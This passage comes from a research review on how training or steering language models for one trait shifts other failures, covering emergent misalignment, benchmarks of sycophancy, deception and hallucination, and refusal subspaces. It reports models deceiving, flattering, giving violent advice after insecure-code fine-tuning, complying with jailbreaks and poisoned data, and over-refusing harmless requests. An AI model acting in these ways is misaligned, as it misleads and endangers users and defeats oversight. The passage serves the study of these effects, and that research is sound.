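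Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, c. The model earns one reward for a correct answer and a separate score for its stated confidence, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the confidence score is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. The developer decides only after training how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. In their language-model tests, this method raised the share of questions answered while also improving accuracy and calibration.

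### Which side effects researchers have measured

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, ran the broadest set of side-effect tests. They gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the whole reply and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. This cut the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. A graded reward, based on the share of claims that were correct, cut it to 51.7%. But the AlpacaEval score fell by 22.8% with the graded reward and only 1.4% with the all-or-nothing one. Chen and colleagues suggest that partial credit rewards changes of style that raise the checker's score.

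On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model abstained more. It kept its accuracy when told to make its best guess, so it had not lost the knowledge. "I don't know" receives the same reward as a correct answer, so the model keeps answering only because of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10%, which limited the side effects that those tests could show.

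*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also tested general abilities after factual training and found that factual and general scores only partly move together. The table lists the main side-effect tests in each study.

| Study | General ability | Instruction following or detail | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Standard benchmarks | AlpacaEval | None |
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | AlpacaEval | None |
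| Liu and colleagues | None | Number of claims | Known and unknown questions |
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | None | Number of claims | Share of answers declined |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Informativeness | Lists of doubtful claims |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning, mathematics, code | Three tests | "I don't know" answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Knowledge, mathematics, code | IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions | None |

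None of these main tests covers character or refusal of harmful requests, although Mahmoud and colleagues found signals for hallucination and refusal in some of the same attention heads. No factuality method appears to have been tested for identity loss.

There are reasons to expect factual training to affect what an assistant says about its own identity. An assistant often learns its name and maker late in training, from few examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that new learning caused a drop of about 21 points on facts the model knew only moderately well, compared with 13 on facts it knew well. A filter that deletes claims unfamiliar to the base model might also delete "I am the shop's assistant". *FLAME* applies its factual training only to requests that a classifier marks as needing facts. The classifier grouped "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" with requests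 for stories and opinions, so the factual training does not cover at least one question about the model's own identity.

An accurate answer can also be wrong for the role a model is playing. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-play across cultures, points out that a model may have learned facts that its character shouldn't know. A model playing a medieval doctor should not explain antibiotics, but a reward for correct answers would encourage it to. *FURINA* (2025) reports that models that are better at role-play tend to hallucinate more. Because this finding compares existing models, which also differ in many other ways, it doesn't show how training a model for accuracy would affect its role-play.

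A shop assistant's role conflicts less with factual accuracy, since it requires correct answers about refunds. But its developers can't assume that factual training will leave the role unchanged. They could check by asking the model "Who are you?", as Tagade and colleagues did, but in several formats. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 described itself almost normally until the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string.

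### Whether accuracy needs its own objective

The best argument for a separate factuality objective is that general preference training rewards long, detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2 70B on preference pairs chosen for instruction following, for factuality, or for both. The win rates are against the model trained only for instruction following.

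| Preference training | AlpacaEval win rate | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction following | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Training for instruction following added more wrong facts than correct ones. Adding the factuality pairs removed more than half of the extra errors without lowering the win rate. The first result resembles the warmth study, in which training for an appealing quality reduced accuracy, which the training did not reward.

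This supports a separate score for accuracy, but not necessarily a separate objective. When Lin and colleagues chose the factuality pairs by a weighted sum of both scores, the win rate was 50.1% and 45.1% of claims were correct, compared with 51.7% and 44.9% when they used the factuality score alone. Applying the factuality pairs to every request, including those for stories and opinions, lowered the win rate to 46.8%. The pairs therefore had to be limited to the right requests, which is a choice about training data.

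A factuality score can also be too narrow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can score well on accuracy and detail with true statements that don't answer the question, so the reward must also cover relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores both truth and coverage of the relevant facts, much as Stoianov and colleagues did for their support agent.

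There is good evidence that better data makes a special objective unnecessary. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on biographies, ordinary fine-tuning restricted to people the model already knew reached 41.2% accuracy, up from 32.7%. Two methods that trained directly on a factuality score reached only 31.9% and 33.2%. Liu and colleagues, who developed Prereq-Tune, ran these rival methods themselves, and in their tests *FLAME*'s first training stage also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

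Data selection isn't reliable either. In the same comparison, training only on familiar topics lowered accuracy on medical subjects from 69.9% to 65.9%. Xu and colleagues compared a similar filter with *PRISM*, which keeps all the data but adds a second loss that lowers the model's confidence in poorly supported factual statements. The filter raised the average factual score of Qwen3-8B from 73.0 to 74.9 but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 71.5 to 67.2. *PRISM* raised both scores, to 75.7 for Qwen and 72.9 for Llama.

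The added loss needs a carefully chosen weight. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 gave the best factual and general averages, 74.5 and 77.1. Both were lower at a weight of 1.0, at 74.1 and 73.9, although the paper describes a trade-off in which heavier weights favour facts over general ability. The figures also look noisy. The IFEval score was 60.8 without the added loss, 53.4 with a weight of 0.01 and 63.4 with a weight of 0.1, and it is hard to see why the smaller weight would lower the score when the larger one raised it.

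Even when data selection works, the developer still has to measure separately what the model knows, using repeated questions, a probe or an uncertainty score. The developer then uses the result to choose training examples instead of adding it to the reward.

Another proposal, which Che and colleagues trace to Kalai and colleagues (2025), is to change the grading. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so graders should penalise errors and state the penalty. This is sound advice for tests, and it would be enough for a perfectly rational test-taker, but a model that learns by small steps can end up refusing questions it could answer. Che and colleagues found that scoring confidence separately, alongside the reward for correct answers, can fix this. Their method trains both in the same run and doesn't need a second set of weights.

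## Experiments that train one fault and measure many others

Researchers can also look for links between failures by training one into a model and seeing which others follow. A few thousand bad examples are often enough to produce the fault, and the effects tend to be large and easy to measure. However, developers usually want to remove a fault, and the side effects of removing it may not be the reverse of those of adding it.

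### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

The best-known experiment of this kind produced emergent misalignment, the effect that Tagade and colleagues tried to reverse with self-recognition training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and a version of their work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers told users to electrocute themselves and others argued for eradicating humanity.

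Training on secure code did not have this effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), presenting the same insecure code as teaching material removed most of the effect. The flaws in the code therefore can't fully explain it, and the apparent intent behind them seems to matter too.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after the fact because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

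Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude harm caused by fine-tuning in general. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

They measured truthfulness separately. Of about 25 runs on the open models, 7 made the model misaligned on a test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Thirteen made it less accurate on TruthfulQA, and 5 did both. If the two effects were unrelated, we would expect three or four runs to show both, so the overlap is weak evidence of a link. The count may understate that link, because it includes only statistically significant effects and leaves out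 near misses. GPT-4o got worse on both, by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence test and 19.5 on TruthfulQA.

The two effects also differed in timing. Misalignment usually appeared late, when the open models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Errors on TruthfulQA followed the learning of the task more closely. (Another way to limit the spread is inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the training data.)

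Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect. All 12 models tested became misaligned, but only 7 became less truthful. The sentence test and the medical advice both concern harm and safety, so some of this misalignment is close to what the models were directly trained to do.

### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that scores eight behaviours separately, including hallucination, sycophancy and deception. They trained eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

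(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a model that deceives in 60% of answers before training and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because its rise of 20 points is half of the 40 points that remained. The table shows averages over the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
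| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The same kinds of bad data made Gemma-3-4B hallucinate more without making it more sycophantic, while Gemma-4-31B changed almost only in deception. The deception scores make the increases look larger than they are, because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of answers before training. For a model that started at 60%, a score of 0.425 means a rise of 17 percentage points, to 77%.

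The rows for Ministral and Qwen3.8-27B need particular caution. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on ability tests and often became incoherent, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but the LoRA adapters covered only part of its unusual architecture, so full fine-tuning might affect it more. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in very large models. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets in EMERGE, with an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions. The effect may therefore require a very large model when the training data is insecure code, but not when it is bad data in general.

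Training models to give sycophantic or hallucinated answers also made them worse in other ways. One dataset of sycophantic answers raised the other behaviours by an average of 0.33, and one of hallucinated answers raised them by 0.31.

A single misalignment rate measures the total amount of bad behaviour fairly well, but is much less informative about which behaviours changed. The rate on Betley's eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change across EMERGE's behaviours. However, Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, and in 68% of them at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. When they remeasured the same model on different samples of questions, the largest difference in any behaviour was typically only 0.07.

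How far the damage spreads also varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning on bad data could predict some of this variation.

### Forecasting which faults will emerge

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects before training. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance. Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one subject, such as invented medical statistics or flattery about business plans. Six contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 are versions of two real instruction and chat datasets, and ten of these versions have bad examples mixed in.

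For each failure mode, the models answer 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each. One of the four options shows the fault. Chen and colleagues count a fault as having emerged only if the result after fine-tuning passes two tests. The rise must be consistent across questions, according to a Wilcoxon test that compares each question before and after. It must also exceed the drift that harmless training causes in the same model:

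average rise > μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise across six harmless fine-tuning runs. Chen and colleagues choose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless results exceed the threshold. For example, if harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 3, sycophancy has to rise by more than 1.7 points to count. This rule serves the same purpose as the control run that a targeted fix requires.

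Each case in the benchmark combines one model, one dataset and one failure mode. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, or 22%. The cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs on nine datasets, so they are not independent experiments.

In the cases set aside for developing the forecaster, the dataset explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model 19% and the failure mode 8%. The remaining 40% reflects combinations of model and dataset, along with noise. The three explained shares are upper limits because the analysis calculates its averages from the same results it explains. Even so, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model, and a dataset that caused one fault usually caused several.

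The forecaster has an AI model inspect the dataset and report any bad patterns. A second model scores how strongly the data pushes towards each fault. A simple statistical formula then combines this score with the highest score for any fault, how often the fault emerges in general, and how often the target model already shows it.

Chen and colleagues measure success mainly with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the fault emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecaster scored 0.801, which means it correctly ranked about 80% of the 31,445 such pairs in the test set (95 times 331). Claude Opus 4.6, the best model that received only a direct prompt, scored 0.653.

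A version given only how common the fault was and how the model behaved beforehand reached 0.736, so reading the data accounts for only part of this advantage. Reading the data mainly helped to identify dangerous datasets. Among cases with the same dataset, it did not improve predictions of which faults would emerge, and the score for the particular fault was almost interchangeable with the highest score for any fault. Bad data may change models in one general way, or the scoring model may have been unable to distinguish between different effects.

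### What multiple-choice questions miss

Like the two-option version of TruthfulQA, AlignmentForecastBench is limited to measuring which answer a model picks, so it doesn't measure how often the model would write a bad answer itself.

The changes can also be tiny. The models rarely chose the bad option before training, and for 15% of the faults that emerged after training on data other than the harmless question sets, they chose it less than one percentage point more often afterward. A rise that small can be statistically significant without mattering to users.

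Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly when they used their forecasts to clean training data. They removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. The average rise in bad answers on the multiple-choice measure was 1.17 percentage points with the cleaned data and 1.28 with the full data. They then used Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with the model under test and another rates its behaviour. Over 1,500 conversations per version, the average concern rating on a scale from 1 to 10 was 2.91 with the cleaned data and 2.95 with the full data, a difference well within the margin of error.

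Removing the same number of examples at random lowered the multiple-choice figure further, to 0.73 points. On two other models, removing examples based on the forecasts worked better than random removal. The forecaster's results are therefore stronger evidence that side effects depend on the data than that developers can already prevent them by filtering it.

Results on both benchmarks show that training a model to hallucinate can cause other faults, but neither benchmark measures identity loss, so both could miss a model losing its role.

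### Limiting sycophancy and testing refusal

A less sycophantic model might also refuse harmful requests more often, because it is less eager to please. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* on Qwen3.5 base models (the versions before chat training) with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. They then ran the model's activations on both answers through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the feature most strongly associated with the sycophantic answers. Adding this feature while a model was answering made its answers more sycophantic.

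Next they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. During this training, they changed the activation h at one layer to

h′ = h + βv

where v is the direction of the sycophancy feature and β is the dose. After training they removed the addition and tested the model without it.

A positive dose supplies some of the sycophancy that the examples require, so the weights have less of it to learn. In a simplified version of their account, let w be how strongly training pulls the model towards the examples and ρ how strongly the model resists change. After the addition is gone, the model's own activation along the feature is lower than after ordinary fine-tuning by

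β · w / (w + ρ)

If w is three times ρ, a dose of 4 leaves sycophancy 3 units lower. A negative dose should leave the model more sycophantic.

At small doses, sycophancy fell sharply while refusals barely changed. The largest model gave 345 sycophantic answers out of 400 after ordinary fine-tuning and 131 after fine-tuning with a dose of 5, a drop of 62%. Its refusals rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296 harmful requests, or by 2.1%. Even if no request had switched from refused to answered, a gain of five would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

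The results from the other models did not support the hope either. In the smallest model, the same dose lowered sycophancy by 43 percentage points but also lowered refusal by 7.1 points. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a dose of 40 reduced sycophancy substantially and refusal slightly. Negative doses made all three models more sycophantic, but barely changed refusal in two and slightly lowered it in the third. The weak link with refusal is more surprising because the feature came partly from pairs in which the sycophantic answer went along with a harmful request.

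However, the result depends on the dose. At a dose of 10, the smallest model's direct refusals rose from 124 to 224. A drop in sycophancy can therefore come with many more refusals, but it doesn't have to.

### Refusal under pressure

Wang and colleagues then added a short appeal to each harmful request. The appeals used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, and urged the model to answer directly. For this test they used different doses, with 10 for the smallest model, 80 for the middle one and 30 for the largest.

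| Model and training | Refusal of direct requests | Refusal under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, before training | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B, with the feature | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B, before training | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B, with the feature | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B, before training | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
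| 35B, with the feature | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Sycophancy training weakened refusal under pressure in all three models. Adding the feature during training prevented about 95% of that loss in the largest model and 57% in the 9B model, while the smallest model refused more often under pressure than it had before training. Wang and colleagues also compared the two fine-tuned versions of the largest model on requests that both refused when asked directly. Under pressure, the version trained without the feature helped with 54 requests that the version trained with it did not, and there were no cases of the reverse. This difference is much too large to be due to chance.

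The untrained models refused more often with the appeals than without them. Phrases such as "do not refuse" may have made the requests look harmful. The test therefore measures how models respond to these particular appeals, which may differ from the pressure of a long argument with a customer.

### What the random directions show

Adding any direction to a model's activations might disturb training enough to reduce sycophancy. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three randomly chosen features in each model. They compared positive and negative doses of 1, 2 and 5, since a real sycophancy feature should have opposite effects when its sign changes.

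In the largest model, the sycophancy rate for the chosen feature was 41 percentage points higher after negative doses than after positive ones. For the random features, the differences were −14.5, −6 and +15 points. The chosen feature also had the largest difference in the other two models, although in the 9B model it was only 6.5 points. At small doses, the method therefore seems to act on sycophancy in particular.

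At higher doses, random features reduced sycophancy in the largest model at least as much as the chosen feature did. They also increased direct refusal at least as much, so Wang and colleagues can't attribute the chosen feature's gains in direct refusal to lower sycophancy.

The 95% figure shows that the method can limit damage, but not that sycophancy caused it. The pressure test had no random-feature control, which is a serious gap. The largest model's dose in that test was 30, high enough for random features to have similar effects on sycophancy. The addition may have made the model learn less from the bad examples, so that it kept more of its original refusal. Wang and colleagues also describe some of the training settings behind the pressure results as exploratory.

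### One preference dataset and five measures

Training on deliberately bad examples is an extreme case. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) instead studied ordinary preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study used Llama-7B and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards. The training data was a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, collected to make models helpful and harmless.

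Li and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model. The table shows average relative changes from the original models.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better |
| Toxic language | Little change |
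| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower |
| Revealing private information | 12% more |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more |

One general preference dataset thus had very different effects on five measures, but two of those effects may have a common cause. The stereotype test counted how often a model said yes when asked if it agreed with a biased statement. The morality test asked if an immoral action was against human morality, so the right answer was always yes. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore score as more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second.

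Most of the loss of truthfulness and the rise in stereotyping came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitated preferred answers. The extra privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO, which learn from preference comparisons. Changing only the preference objective might therefore have left much of the damage in place.

Lin and colleagues support the finding on truthfulness in a larger model, Llama-2 70B, which made more factual errors after preference training for instruction following. Newer models may be less sensitive to ordinary chat data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on unfiltered UltraChat, the average rise across 15 faults ranged from almost nothing to about 2 percentage points, depending on the model. They used imitation rather than preference training, so their experiment doesn't repeat the 2024 one.

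### Discouraging one kind of flattery

One fault can also replace another without any change to the weights. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a well-reasoned answer and a sycophantic one, then sorted the wrong choices into types. These types include emotional framing, which is offering reassurance instead of reasoning, and hedged sycophancy, which is using vague or cautious wording to avoid disagreeing.

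Each model received a prompt that discouraged its most common errors. The prompts mostly backfired. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, and only one model improved. Emotional errors in Cohere's Command R+ fell from three to two, but hedged errors rose from six to twelve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emotional errors fell from one to none, but its hedged errors rose from two to four.

These counts come from a test of only 75 questions, and the models classified their own errors. For most models, the counts are too small to show a reliable shift from one type of error to another. They do show why a shop should not rely on a count of openly flattering replies, since its assistant might stop praising customers but start giving vague answers when customers misstate the returns policy.

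When Pandey and colleagues added a direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered, its overall accuracy rose from about 67% to 76%. The published percentages are consistent with emotional errors falling from seven to two and hedged errors rising from four to seven. But the baseline seems to come from a different set of 45 questions, which may explain some of the shift.

### Installing a fault and removing one

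Most of the training experiments in this section added a fault or limited how much of it a model learned, and the forecasting benchmark records only increases in bad behaviour. Even if training a model to flatter also makes it fabricate, separate evidence is needed to show that training it not to flatter will make it more accurate.

Bad examples should have more influence than good ones because the model is less likely to give the bad answers already. In Wang and colleagues' simplified account, training pushes the model towards an answer with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that answer. Suppose an assistant states the correct refund limit 95% of the time and an invented one 5% of the time. An example with the invented limit has a strength of 0.95, and one with the correct limit has a strength of 0.05. The difference is much smaller for a more common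 fault. If the assistant invents the limit 40% of the time, the strengths are 0.6 and 0.4.

Domingues and colleagues have some indirect evidence of this asymmetry. For 12 of their 13 bad datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers. This training hardly changed the average across the eight behaviours, even though deception could have fallen a lot. But the good answers did not target a fault that the models already had, and an average change near zero could hide improvements in some behaviours and losses in others.

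The steering results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding the sycophancy feature while the smallest model was answering turned 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting the same amount made only 57.4% of its sycophantic answers independent. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so they aren't exactly comparable.

Removing a recently installed fault can have broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a few correct answers could suppress emergent misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. The factual data that Tagade and colleagues used had a similar effect on GPT-4.1. In both cases the model had behaved well before the bad training, so the repair probably only had to restore old behaviour. *Persona Features* warns against assuming that light fine-tuning will fix other faults.

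Some of these repairs may also be harder than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Experiments that correct a fault the model already had are a better practical guide than those that install one, and their side effects have been mixed. For example, the character training that reduced Gemma's frustration also reduced its misbehaviour but made it worse at catching errors.

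To learn how identity loss and fabrication are related, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to abandon its role more often and another copy of the same model to keep it more reliably, with matched control runs for both. If the first copy invented more policies but the second invented no fewer, the bad examples may have made the first copy a worse assistant in general. Training a model to keep its role would then be unlikely to reduce fabrication, even though the two faults had appeared together.

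## Studies of whether different failures share internal machinery

The training experiments show that some faults change together, but not why. The same parts of the model may produce them. Researchers test this by measuring a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and by changing those numbers to see which behaviours change.

### Heads, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and each of 32 layers adds to it in two ways. First, 32 attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. For example, one head might copy "14 days" from the returns policy to the point in the answer where it belongs. Then a block of feed-forward neurons processes each token's list separately.

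A feature direction is a pattern across the list that goes with a concept or behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations for answers that show the behaviour and subtract the average for answers that don't. Multiplying an activation h by the direction w, number by number, and adding up the results gives a reading of how strongly the behaviour is present. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model is answering:

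h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, and that truthfulness was the direction (1, 0) and refusal the direction (0, 1). Steering by 2 towards truthfulness moves an activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the refusal reading stays at 1 because the two directions are at right angles. Now suppose that refusal is instead the direction (−0.6, 0.8), which points partly away from truthfulness. The same steering lowers the refusal reading from 0.2 to −1.0. This drop of 1.2 is the steering amount, 2, multiplied by 0.6, the magnitude of the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

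A developer can avoid the drop by subtracting the part of the push that lies along the refusal direction. This changes the push from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.48), which leaves the refusal reading unchanged but raises truthfulness only 64% as much. The correction removes more of the intended effect as the overlap between the two directions grows.

In thousands of dimensions instead of two, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.2 is far larger than chance would typically produce. Accidental overlap is larger in real activations, because they vary mostly along fewer directions. The two-dimensional picture also leaves out the later layers, which can mix two signals that were separate where the researchers measured them.

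*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction predicted how steering would affect safety in six models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal, succeeded more often the further the steering direction pointed away from the refusal direction.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports significant links in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested in three models, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Many of these side effects came from a single axis that runs from terse to elaborate answers. Two behaviours can therefore appear to share machinery just because both are associated with longer answers.

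### Steering towards the truth

The most direct evidence of shared machinery is for fabrication and refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues tried two existing methods on Llama-3-8B, one that strengthens attention heads associated with truthful answers and one that adds a learned "truthful" direction. Both made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

They then made their own direction by training a LoRA adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The adapter had rank 1, so everything it added to the activations lay along a single line. Adding this direction made the model less accurate, and subtracting it made the model more accurate.

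Every setting that greatly improved accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions also greatly increased compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 26.1% and harmful compliance rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. An intermediate setting gave about half of the accuracy gain, with 28% harmful compliance. At mild settings, both changes were small.

Strong steering might simply damage the model, with refusal among the first abilities to fail. The rise in accuracy is evidence against total collapse, since a model that wrote nonsense should not answer more questions correctly. But Mahmoud and colleagues report no test of the steered model's fluency or general ability, so it could still be partly damaged. Some of the "harmful" answers might be garbled text, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety judges can flag meaningless replies as unsafe.

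Other steering experiments show where such damage can begin. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered a compressed version of the same model and counted how many replies were still valid. More than 88% were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4. The two studies' strengths are not comparable because their steering directions have different lengths, but the other study could easily have included the same check.

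A second useful check is to steer by the same amount in random directions, as Wang and colleagues did in their sycophancy experiment. If random steering also broke refusal, the effect would have little to do with truthfulness. Steering Llama-3-8B the opposite way, towards hallucination, lowered harmful compliance on AdvBench, but only from about four requests in 500 to one.

Because TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, the direction may stop a model from repeating myths without stopping it from making up a refund limit.

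### Attention heads that affect both

To find the components responsible, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time. For each question they had a right answer and a wrong one, and they measured how much the log-probability of each fell without the head. A head's score is

drop for the wrong answer − drop for the right answer

If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the score is 0.4, so the head was raising the wrong answer's log-probability more than the right answer's. They called heads with positive scores hallucination heads. They found refusal heads the same way, using harmful requests and comparing a refusal with a harmful reply.

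The hallucination heads and refusal heads overlapped, and steering towards truthfulness weakened both. This fits the idea that the side effect passes through shared components. Suppressing the top 20 overlapping heads in the unsteered model sharply increased compliance with harmful requests.

That last test confirms that the shared heads matter for refusal, which was the reason for selecting them. A stronger test would suppress 20 refusal heads outside the overlap and compare the effects on both behaviours. The size of the overlap should also be compared with chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random groups of 100 would share about ten.

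### Keeping updates out of the refusal subspace

A head can carry several signals at once, so freezing the shared heads would also block useful learning. Mahmoud and colleagues instead separated the signals with a sparse autoencoder, whose features each tend to have a narrower meaning than a whole head. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of network to find their sycophancy feature.

They ran the shared heads' activations through the autoencoder and kept the features related to refusal but not to hallucination. Together these features span a refusal subspace, the set of all directions that can be made by combining them. At every training step, the method removes the part of the gradient g that lies in this subspace:

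g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where Π(g) is that part. It is the same correction as in the two-number example, applied to the training update instead of the activation.

They tested the repair by fine-tuning on commonsense questions. In a second run, 10% of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Llama-3-8B | Average on seven tasks | Harmful compliance on AdvBench | TruthfulQA (one right option) |
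|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.8% | 34.8% |
| LoRA, clean data | 76.4% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| With the repair, clean data | 75.1% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| LoRA, poisoned data | 75.4% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| With the repair, poisoned data | 73.6% | 4.0% | 37.8% |

The repair is more impressive with poisoned data, where it prevented nearly all of the rise in harmful compliance and lowered average accuracy by less than two points. With clean data, ordinary LoRA did little harm, so there was less to repair. The paper also claims a 19-point gain in average accuracy over fine-tuning without LoRA, but its scores for the seven tasks show a gain of about 6 points.

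The repair used 200 harmful prompts that the plain LoRA runs did not, which may explain some of its advantage. The experiment shows that a model can learn a new task, commonsense reasoning, without losing refusal. It did not test the original problem, which was whether a model can gain 12 points of truthfulness without losing refusal.

Related work on steering suggests such a correction could work there too. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered models towards traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking, which made jailbreaks more successful. Subtracting the usual refusal direction from the steering direction helped only a little. They then searched for a single direction whose removal would restore refusal, while limiting how much the intended effect could shrink and how many harmless requests the model could refuse. Removing that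 direction returned attack success to roughly its original level or below and kept most of the intended effect.

When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals, the search found directions that made the model refuse many harmless requests. A shop would face the same problem if it protected its model's refusals but didn't test the model on ordinary questions about kitchen knives.

### Different kinds of agreement

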